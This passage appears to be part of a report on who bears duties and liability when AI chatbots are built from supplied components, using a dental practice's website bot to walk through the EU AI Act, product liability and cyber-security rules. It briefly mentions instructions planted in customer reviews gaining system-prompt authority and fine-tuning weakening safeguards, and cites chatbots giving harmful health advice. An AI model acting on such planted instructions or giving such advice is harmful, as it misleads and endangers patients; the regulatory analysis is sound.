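A small deployer that doesn't understand the software well enough to test it can still say which answers would be harmful, and its supplier can test for them. NEDA could have written down that Tessa must never recommend weight loss, along with 20 questions that might lead it to do so, and Cass could have run those questions before each upgrade. A dental practice could likewise list the five questions that worry its dentists most, and the agency or plugin maker could turn them into a test.

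### What a four-chair practice can do

Some duties need no technical skill, provided that somebody else has built the means to carry them out.

| Duty | What the practice does | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the use | Allows bookings and parking questions but not advice on medicines | Settings that enforce the choice |
| Tell users | Says above the chat window that patients are talking to a machine | A notice that appears by default |
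| Keep a human contact | Gives a phone number that somebody answers | A way for the bot to pass patients on |
| Report bad answers | Reads a few conversations each week | Logs it can open, and an address for reports |
| Switch the bot off | Turns it off when something looks wrong | A button and a login of its own |

Choosing what the bot is used for probably achieves the most for the least effort. If the software limits the bot to taking bookings, nobody has to check whether it gives good advice about painkillers. The practice can also make this choice before it signs a contract, while it can still pick another product.

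Reading a small sample of logs will usually catch common faults but miss rare ones. Suppose the receptionist reads ten conversations a week, chosen at random. If one conversation in 50 contains a bad answer, there is an 18% chance of finding one in the first week and a 93% chance within 13 weeks. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance within 13 weeks is 12%. The plugin maker, which may have logs from thousands of sites, is much better placed to find rare faults.

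Switching the bot off is the only item on the list that stops harm immediately. At the dealership, Fullpath did this, although the bot was on the dealer's own website. A practice could rehearse it once a year in a few minutes. The receptionist would turn the bot off, check that the website shows the phone number instead, and turn the bot back on. If the receptionist has to ring the agency to find out how, the practice should ask for its own login so that staff can turn the bot off when the agency is closed.

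## What does the EU AI Act ask of each link?

New York's hiring law put duties only on employers, whereas the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides them between the companies that supply an AI system and the organisations that use it. The Act's requirements depend on how the system is used. It bans a few practices outright, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring in detail, and requires little more than transparency for ordinary chatbots. If the dental practice were in the EU, it could have almost no duties or a great many, depending on how it used the same software.

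EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed most of the high-risk duties to the end of 2027 or later. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to apply.

The table gives the dates now in force. The dates for Article 50 come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and the dates for high-risk uses come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

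| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | AI Act providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Give integrators information about a model (Article 53) | Model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | The chatbot's AI Act provider | 2 August 2026 |
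| Mark AI output so that software can detect it (Article 50(2)) | The chatbot's AI Act provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes and some published AI texts (Article 50(4)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (Articles 25 and 26) | AI Act providers, their suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
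| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | AI Act providers, their suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that lawmakers added "nudification" apps to the prohibited practices, so the apps outsiders kept finding in app stores now break EU law as well as the stores' rules.

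### Roles in the dental practice's chain

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus kept both definitions. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that "authority" means responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how the organisation uses it, and doesn't require technical control. The practice is therefore a deployer even though nobody there could change the software.

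The roles are clearest in the intermediary design. Chatbase sells a chatbot under its own name to businesses, which can add it to their websites as is. This closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a provider under the AI Act. OpenAI is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which carries separate duties.

The site-key design is harder to classify. AI Engine provides a working chatbot only after someone connects an OpenAI account and chooses the settings. The Commission's example covers products that customers can use "without the need for modifications or additional components", and the OpenAI account looks like an additional component. On that reading, the plugin is only part of an AI system, and the practice is both AI Act provider and deployer because it had its agency develop the system and put it into service under the practice's own name. But Meow Apps offers a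 chatbot feature under its own name, and few buyers would think they had developed an AI system by pasting in a key. Slaughter and May complains that there is still little guidance on where one AI "system" ends and the next begins. A practice that picks the cheaper design could take on an AI Act provider's duties without realising it.

The agency does most of the work but usually has no role of its own under the Act. According to the European Commission, an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. However, an agency that trains the chatbot on new data and sells it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system under the Act. An agency that merely resells Chatbase's product may be a "distributor", but the Act's duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems.

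WordPress and the host usually have no role either. Companies that only host or transmit AI content are not deployers, and Article 50 doesn't cover makers of open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. SiteGround may have done more than host, since it reportedly installed an AI plugin without being asked. A site owner who never noticed the plugin can hardly have decided to use it.

| Link | Chatbot hosted by Chatbase | AI Engine with the practice's own key |
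|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI Act provider of the model | AI Act provider of the model |
| Chatbase or Meow Apps | AI Act provider of the chatbot | Unclear: AI Act provider, or supplier of a component |
| Agency | Contractor, unless it sells a modified bot under its own name | Contractor, with the same exception |
| Practice | Deployer | Deployer, and possibly AI Act provider |
| CMS and host | Usually none | Usually none |

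### What a model provider has to pass on

Under Article 53, a model provider has to give companies that want to build its model into an AI system enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation covers the tasks the model is suited to, the usage rules, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data, among other things. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

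Chatbase can use this right because it builds AI systems, but the practice can't if it is only a deployer. For an ordinary chatbot, nothing in the Act requires Chatbase to pass on what it has learned. The Act makes instructions for deployers compulsory only for high-risk systems. The information that OpenAI must give Chatbase may therefore never reach the practice.

The documentation also describes the model on its own. A plugin maker wouldn't have learned from it that adding customers' reviews to the system prompt makes instructions planted in those reviews more effective, because that depends on the plugin's code.

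An integrator that modifies a model may become a provider of the model itself under the AI Act and have to write such documentation. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which a modification crosses if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company that can't find out the original figure may instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The integrator's new duties cover only the modification.

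Hardly any plugin maker will come close. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on the text of 200 web pages, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a page, and runs through the text three times. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 600,000 tokens = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is more than 90,000 times as high. System prompts and retrieval don't train the model, so they don't count.

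The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it measures computing power rather than danger. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, which was one reason Williams, Schuett and Anderljung considered rules for downstream developers. The threshold also applies only to the model. If the agency sells its fine-tuned bot under its own name, it becomes the chatbot's provider under the AI Act and has to tell patients that they are talking to an AI, however little computing power it used.

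### Telling patients that they face an AI

Article 50(1) gives this duty to the AI Act provider, not the deployer. Chatbase must design its chatbot so that patients learn they are dealing with an AI by the first exchange at the latest. This is a sensible choice under the four tests for a control, because Chatbase can write the notice without knowing anything about the practice, the cost per site is close to zero, and the notice reaches every site by default.

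The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI applies when four conditions hold: the system is AI, its maker intends it for a two-way exchange, the exchange is direct, and the other party is a human. The European Commission excludes simple rule-based replies. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa was in the US, but it shows how this exclusion could apply in Europe. Tessa as originally designed would probably have needed no notice. Once Cass added generative answers, Tessa would have needed one, and Cass would most likely have had to provide it because it made the change.

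A booking agent triggers the duty, but a receptionist who uses AI to draft emails and checks them before sending doesn't, because the patient is corresponding with the receptionist. The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so if a patient's AI assistant rings the practice to ask for an appointment, the receptionist should learn that the caller is an AI and which patient it is calling for.

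There is an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission reads it narrowly. A chatbot called "Emma" with a photograph of a smiling nurse would be unlikely to qualify. If a bot is open to the general public, the assessment must also take account of children, older people and people with disabilities, and dentists treat many patients from all three groups.

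The disclosure rule is weakest after installation. The Commission holds AI Act providers responsible for informing people throughout the life of the system "as placed on the market", but Article 50(1) contains no matching duty for deployers. If the agency hides the notice because it spoils the look of the page, the practice hasn't clearly broken this article. Chatbase could prevent that by building the notice into the chat window, with no setting to remove it.

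### Marks that the plugin maker can't add

Article 50(2) works less well in a chain. It requires providers of generative systems, as the Act defines them, to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. One of the more advanced methods for text is a statistical watermark, which slightly shifts the model's choice of words to leave a detectable pattern. Chatbase can't influence that choice because it receives finished text from OpenAI. It could add invisible characters, but these are easily lost and can interfere with searching and copying.

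Model providers could do the marking, but the article doesn't apply to them in that role, so the duty falls on integrators, one link down the chain. Slaughter and May calls this "an odd quirk" and reports that integrators are already pressing model providers for marking tools. The Commission encourages model providers to help, and Google and Anthropic have developed text watermarks, but integrators are expected to rely on commercial pressure to get that help.

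This may matter little for the dental chatbot, because the code of practice on marking exempts texts of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which should cover most answers about parking.

The practice itself must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts public health as such a matter, so an article on fluoride that an agent writes and posts on the practice's website could need a label. No label is needed if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for the article. A dentist could do this in ten minutes, but it would not be enough for an agency employee to correct the spelling.

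National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The EU's AI Office steps in mainly when one company supplies both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the system is part of a very large platform. A national authority would normally handle a Chatbase chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although authorities can take a small company's size into account.

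### A softer duty to train staff

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is the only one that applies to every provider and deployer under the AI Act, whatever the risk. The Omnibus weakened it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

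A small practice can meet this requirement, for example by spending half an hour showing the receptionist and the dentists where the chatbot gets its answers, what it tends to get wrong and how to switch it off. The wording about people who act on an organisation's behalf seems to include the agency's staff, so the practice would also have to support their AI literacy, even though it hired them because they knew more about software.

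### The same chatbot ranks job applicants

Now suppose the practice gets 60 applications for a receptionist job, and the manager pastes the CVs into the chatbot's dashboard and asks for a ranking. The software hasn't changed, but the Act lists selecting and evaluating job applicants among its high-risk uses.

The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants by suitability is almost certainly profiling. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many companies expect. Splitting the job in two, so that the chatbot scores each CV and a spreadsheet sorts the scores, probably wouldn't avoid high-risk classification either, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by Slaughter and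 May, state that "split architectures are assessed as a whole".

The manager's request can also change the practice's legal role. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a copy of the amended text on the Commission's website, sets out how this happens under Article 25(1)(c):

1. An AI system is already on the market, and its AI Act provider's intended purpose for it is not high-risk. Instructions and sales materials count as evidence of that purpose, and for this chatbot it is customer service.
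2. Somebody changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Here the practice does so by using it to rank applicants.
3. The law then treats that organisation as the AI Act provider of a high-risk system.
4. Chatbase stops being the AI Act provider of that specific system.

The article also covers general-purpose systems, so using an assistant such as ChatGPT wouldn't avoid the problem. The article doesn't define how much somebody has to do to "modify" a system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely be enough.

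From 2 December 2027, the practice would therefore have the duties of a company that makes hiring software. These include risk and quality management systems, data governance, technical documentation, tests of accuracy and security, a formal conformity assessment before use, and monitoring afterwards. The Commission plans simplified rules on quality management for small firms, but a practice with ten employees could not do most of the rest, even in simplified form.

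Chatbase would have to help the practice. The Omnibus spelled out that the original AI Act provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But Chatbase has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms of service might therefore leave the practice to meet all of the duties without Chatbase's help. Such a sentence may not be enough, since the Commission's draft guidelines, as Slaughter and May reads them, discuss the limits of relying on terms of use.

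Article 25(1)(c) gives the heaviest duties to the link least able to perform them because only the practice knows that it has started ranking applicants. Chatbase can't document a use that it never planned and may never see. In effect, the rule works as a prohibition for small firms. It is useful if they know about it, but a manager who pastes in 60 CVs probably doesn't.

Buying a tool that its vendor sells for hiring staff is safer. The vendor is then the provider under the AI Act and has to do the testing and documentation, and the practice is only a deployer.

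### Deployer duties in a ten-person firm

Deployers of high-risk systems still have many duties under Article 26. The table below, based on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, leaves out those that concern only public authorities or the police. The second column assumes that the practice has bought a purpose-built hiring tool.

| Duty | Could a ten-person firm meet it without help? |
|---|---|
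| Use the system according to its instructions | No, it needs clear instructions from the vendor |
| Assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority | Partly: it can choose the person but needs training material |
| Make sure that the data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Partly: it can check what it enters, but not what the tool needs |
| Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Partly: it can report what it notices |
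| Suspend use when the system may present a risk | Yes, with a login of its own |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Only if the product creates logs and lets the firm store them |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Yes |
| Tell applicants that the system helps to make the decision | Yes |
| Use the vendor's information in a data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one | No, it needs that information first |
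| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes |

The firm can fulfil duties to inform people or to stop using the tool without help, but it depends on the vendor whenever it has to judge whether the tool works well. For example, a practice that hires one receptionist every two years will never have enough cases to notice that a tool systematically ranks older applicants lower.

The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent" that the logs are under their control. Providers under the Act have a similar limit, and Schnurr points out that a company that calls a model through an API typically can't see the model provider's logs. An applicant who complains after three months, well past OpenAI's usual 30-day limit for abuse logs, may find that the vendor still has the ranking but nobody has the model provider's record of the request.

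If the practice had repurposed its chatbot instead, it would be both provider and deployer under the AI Act. It would then have to write the instructions that Article 26 requires it to follow.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the AI Act provider needs to comply. A hiring-software vendor that uses OpenAI's model would need such an agreement with OpenAI.

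The duty doesn't extend to suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, so WordPress and an open-source plugin would not have to sign anything. The exemption spares volunteers from answering compliance questions from every company that uses their code, but a faulty permission check does the same damage under any licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so their makers have to sign even if the model is open source.

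Schnurr's study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, examines whether these agreements can work. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for a separate agreement between the maker of the high-risk system and each supplier. But the maker can't sign agreements with suppliers beyond its accountability horizon. For example, an AI agent might call a web search service for the first time while evaluating an applicant, before the maker and the search company could have signed an agreement. The open-source exception doesn't help either, because a free web service is rarely open source.

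Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain. The maker would sign agreements only with its direct suppliers, which would get the information they needed from their own suppliers. Suppose 1,000 small firms build hiring tools on one intermediary's platform, which relies on four other suppliers. If every firm signed agreements with the intermediary and all four suppliers, the firms would need 5,000 contracts. In a chain, the firms would need 1,000 contracts and the intermediary would need four.

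The chain reduces paperwork, but warnings can again be lost at each hand-off. Schnurr's other proposals would reduce this loss. Suppliers would publish general information, so that nobody has to forward it, and would send out notices of updates and newly discovered risks without waiting for a request. Makers would request any information specific to their own use. The most sensitive information could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, though Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this.

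Two of Schnurr's recommendations fit together badly. Schnurr would limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker about the high-risk system. In a chain, the model provider often has no such contract, so it would owe the maker nothing under the article, and its duties to the intermediary would depend on the contract between them. Schnurr recognises that the article largely leaves out these upstream exchanges and asks for guidance on them. An intermediary as large as Microsoft could probably negotiate good terms with OpenAI, but a plugin maker with three employees would have to accept whatever terms OpenAI offered.

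Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they knew of and accepted such use. Schnurr's reason is that a company selling a general web service shouldn't inherit duties designed for hiring software. That seems fair to the search company in the example. The limits also suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, supported the series that includes the study, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

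The Commission has promised to settle some of this. Its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AI Office may also draft model contract terms, which would be voluntary and free to use. The duties are still a year away, but the Commission published its final transparency guidelines only 13 days before Article 50 took effect. If the value-chain guidelines came equally late, a small vendor would have no time to renegotiate with its suppliers.

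### Ordinary chatbots fall outside most of this

The rules on written agreements, deployer monitoring, logs and incident reports do not apply to a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments. Suppose the bot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Under the AI Act, Chatbase must tell the patient that the answer came from an AI, and the practice must support its staff's AI literacy. Neither duty requires anyone to test the bot with questions about medicines. A receptionist who noticed the answer would have no duty under Article 26 to report it to Chatbase, because the article covers only high-risk systems.

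The boundary of the high-risk category is somewhat unclear. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a bot that sorted patients by urgency might be high-risk, and software that diagnoses a condition may count as a medical device. A single instruction to send anyone with heavy bleeding to an emergency number probably wouldn't put a bot in the high-risk category, but a cautious supplier might remove it to avoid the high-risk rules, which would make the bot less safe.

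Defenders of this arrangement can reply that the AI Act was not meant to work alone. It expressly leaves EU data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in place, and separate laws deal with compensation and cybersecurity. Schnurr adds that the EU's general market surveillance rules cover every AI system within the Act's scope, whatever its risk class. A provider under the Act must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Extending the high-risk duties to every chatbot would also burden many firms whose bots do little more than give opening hours.

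This answers part of the objection. Chatbase would have to act once it had reason to believe its bot was dangerous, but the market surveillance rules don't require it to monitor the bot to find out. The duty wouldn't arise if the receptionist reported no problem and nobody at Chatbase read the logs.

Data protection law goes further in requiring a written contract between the practice and any company that handles patients' data for it. The company must impose equivalent obligations on its own subcontractors. These rules apply to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, and small firms generally comply by accepting the supplier's standard terms. Agreements along a whole chain are therefore possible even for a dental practice. But these contracts concern the handling of personal data, so they would oblige Chatbase to protect what a patient wrote about a toothache, not to check the dose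 the bot recommended in reply.

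## Who pays when a chain causes harm?

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't compensate the people they injure. Suppose the dental practice's chatbot tells a patient with toothache to take twice the safe daily dose of paracetamol. The patient follows the advice for several days, damages their liver and loses €9,000 in medical costs and wages. The patient could sue the practice for negligence but would have to show that it was careless, and it may not have been if it bought a well-known chatbot and followed the instructions.

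Product liability offers another route, because a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software, and member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

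### Is a wrong dose a defect?

Under the Directive, software is a product whether customers run it on their own server or use it over the internet, so both AI Engine and Chatbase's service qualify. The Directive does not count information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

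Chatbase could argue that its bot's answer is the same kind of bad advice. The patient's better argument is that the software's behaviour is defective. A chatbot composes a new answer for each patient, whereas a newspaper prints one text that an editor could have checked. Under the Directive, manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. No court has applied the new rules yet, so the outcome is uncertain.

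A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and intended users. It is foreseeable that dental patients in pain will ask about painkillers. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat window saying that AI makes mistakes would not defeat the claim.

The old rules still cover products that were on the market before 9 December. That may include the practice's current chatbot, although it is hard to say when a hosted service that changes every week reached the market. A product that is substantially modified counts as a new product. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Adding generative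 answers to the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, as Cass did, would probably have met both conditions, but replacing one language model with a similar one probably wouldn't.

### Which companies the patient can sue

In the intermediary design, Chatbase is the manufacturer and OpenAI most likely supplies a component, because the Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services. If the model was defective and made the chatbot defective, both companies are jointly and severally liable, which means the patient can collect the full €9,000 from either one. The companies then divide the loss under national law. If a court assigns 70% to Chatbase and 30% to OpenAI, and Chatbase has paid the patient in full, it can recover €2,700 from OpenAI. If Chatbase is bankrupt, the patient can still collect all €9,000 from OpenAI.

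OpenAI would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of Chatbase's product. In the water-bottle experiments with planted reviews, this defence seems to assign the loss to the right party, because the plugin's code gave a stranger's text the same authority as the system prompt and only the plugin maker could change that code.

Responsibility is less clear when the practice uses AI Engine with its own OpenAI account. Meow Apps is responsible for the plugin. A manufacturer is also responsible for another company's component if it presents that component as part of its own product, but not if it merely makes a connection possible or recommends a brand. Meow Apps could argue that the owner chose and connected the model. The patient could still sue OpenAI, since the model is software too, but would need to show that the fault was in the model.

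The practice might even count as a manufacturer itself if it had its agency build a custom chatbot, because the Directive's definition includes anyone who has a product designed for them or develops one for their own use. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that a business that only uses AI internally does not become a manufacturer, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. That seems right for a finished tool, but a practice with a custom chatbot would be in a weaker position than the tax adviser.

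The agency has several ways to become liable:

- It sells a plugin of its own, which makes it a manufacturer.
- It substantially modifies someone else's chatbot without that company's authorisation and supplies the result.
- It resells a chatbot when nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU. The patient can then ask the agency to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied the product, and the agency is liable if it can't do so within a month.

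The last of these could surprise an agency that resells a chatbot bought directly from a company outside the EU. If that company has no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the agency may have nobody to name. Editing only the system prompt is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, because the chatbot's maker expects customers to do it.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If Chatbase used a volunteer's defective code in its product, Chatbase, not the volunteer, would be liable. Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free of charge. Januschewsky thinks, with some hesitation, that a free tool on a company's website would not qualify, and the same reasoning probably applies to the free version of a plugin whose maker also sells a paid one.

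### Evidence from the chat logs

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it in a form a non-specialist can understand. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

Another presumption suits AI particularly well. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection to the injury, the patient only needs to show that the defect or connection is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to establish that difficulty. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

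Still, a court can't order a company to disclose a conversation it never kept. Chatbase keeps conversations until the customer deletes them, so a patient who sues Chatbase can probably get the log. AI Engine stores them on the practice's site, so Meow Apps may have nothing to disclose. The Directive leaves requests to third parties to national law. OpenAI's abuse logs will usually be gone after 30 days. A missing log counts against the manufacturer if the law required the product to keep one, but the AI Act has no such requirement for ordinary chatbots. A patient who has a screenshot of the conversation is in a much better position.

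### Losses outside the rules

The European Union's Directive covers only certain kinds of loss, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Loss in the dental chain | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's liver damage, medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| The patient's private files, if the software destroys them | Yes, if recovery costs money |
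| A day's pay lost because the bot confirmed a booking that failed | No, this is purely economic loss |
| Private conversations that leak | No, not for the loss of privacy itself |
| The practice's appointment diary, if the software erases it | No, this is professional data |
| A large bill after someone steals the practice's API key | No, this is purely economic loss |
| A job that an applicant loses because of a biased ranking | No, discrimination alone doesn't count |

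Most faults that researchers have found in plugins and wrapper apps therefore fall outside product liability, including the database that exposed millions of Chat & Ask AI conversations. Other laws may still provide compensation, such as data protection law for the leak. The new rules do allow some smaller claims because, as Januschewsky points out, they drop the €500 threshold for property damage.

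Someone injured by an attack through a security flaw can still have a valid claim. Suppose an intruder used a missing permission check like those in AI Engine to change the practice's aftercare page, and the chatbot passed the false advice on to a patient. The intruder's role would not reduce the plugin maker's liability. The maker also could not easily blame the practice for failing to install an update, because the flaw existed when the plugin reached the market. By contrast, when a flaw needs fixing because of new risks, a manufacturer is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

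### Late national laws

A directive normally takes effect between private parties only through national law, and many countries are late. By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law and another 12 countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Seven had taken only initial steps, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

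Germany has since transposed the Directive through a law that its parliament passed on 8 October and published on 27 October. Austria closed a consultation on its draft on 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, when Januschewsky checked. Patients in a country that transposes the Directive late may have to rely on the old law, although courts must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

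National versions will also differ. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies may well try this defence, but Finland won't allow it. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for when proof is too difficult, though Reed Smith doubts the Directive permits this. Denmark plans to keep a rule that makes distributors prove they did not cause the danger, which could matter to agencies that resell chatbots.

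### Security duties for plugin makers

Product liability law compensates people after an injury, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software before anyone is hurt. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market by that date.

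The main duties start on 11 December 2027:

- assess the product's security risks and check components from other suppliers
- ship the product with secure default settings
- handle vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years
- provide security updates free of charge, and install them automatically by default where that is feasible.

A company like Meow Apps, which sells a paid version of its plugin, would most likely be a manufacturer under this law. Its duty to report starts only when it learns of an attack, and a security company such as Wordfence may see it first. A 24-hour deadline is also long compared with Patchstack's five-hour median for the most attacked flaws. The duty to inform users could help more, if the message reaches someone who still maintains the site. The main duties may help most, because automatic updates don't require the practice to read anything.

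Organisations that support open-source software without selling it, which the law calls stewards, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but authorities can't fine them. WordPress's non-profit side looks like a steward. The exemption doesn't cover a business that sells WordPress plugins, even if it has only one employee, though authorities can't fine the smallest firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

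In 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the law, WordPress joined Drupal, Joomla and TYPO3 in an open letter asking them to define "commercial activity" more clearly so that the law would not burden volunteers. Many plugin makers have since joined disclosure programmes run by Patchstack, which gives researchers one place to report flaws. Patchstack promotes the service as help with the new law. WordPress.org later decided to hold plugin releases for review. Rafaela found that security fixes waited as long as any other release, which could work against the law's aim of quick fixes.

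National enforcement is also behind schedule. The reporting duties apply directly, but each country has to decide which authority enforces them. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) records that a parliamentary committee approved Germany's bill on 14 October, a month after reporting began.

### How contracts move the loss

The Directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person. Meow Apps' disclaimer therefore couldn't defeat the patient's product liability claim. Companies in the chain can still agree by contract which of them bears the loss after the patient has been paid.

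In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms both generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but left customers to judge whether the model's answers were suitable for their purpose. Under these terms, the customer would bear the risk of a bad medical answer.

A cap based on fees protects small customers least. Suppose the practice spends €10 a month on its own OpenAI account and a court orders it to pay the patient €9,000 for negligence. Even if the fault was in the model, the practice could recover at most €120 under a cap of one year's fees. An intermediary that spends €2 million a year on the same model would have a cap of €2 million. The practice is also less able to negotiate a higher cap.

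The Directive also lets small software makers protect themselves by contract. A company that builds a small maker's component into its product can agree not to recover its losses from that maker. A plugin firm with three employees could ask for this when it sells code to a larger chatbot company, though the buyer could refuse. The patient could still sue the small firm directly. The Directive gives no such guarantee to large component makers, so whether OpenAI's cap would also limit Chatbase's claim for its share of the €9,000 depends on national law.

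Insurance can cover losses that contracts leave with the practice or its agency, but insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, so their introduction doesn't show how many small businesses have lost cover. A dental practice's malpractice and general liability policies may also treat a chatbot's advice differently.

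Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional insurance policies against the new rules. A practice could ask its broker whether its policy would pay if the website's chatbot gave a patient harmful advice. The EU may be slow to learn whether insurance is available, because the Commission's first review of the Directive, which must cover this, is due in December 2030.

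### What courts have decided so far

In the best-known chatbot judgment, the deployer had to pay. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but another page on the airline's site said it gave no such discount after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline said it would comply.

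Nobody sued the chatbot's supplier, so the tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from that company. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Moffatt's loss was purely economic, so the EU's new product liability rules would not have covered it.

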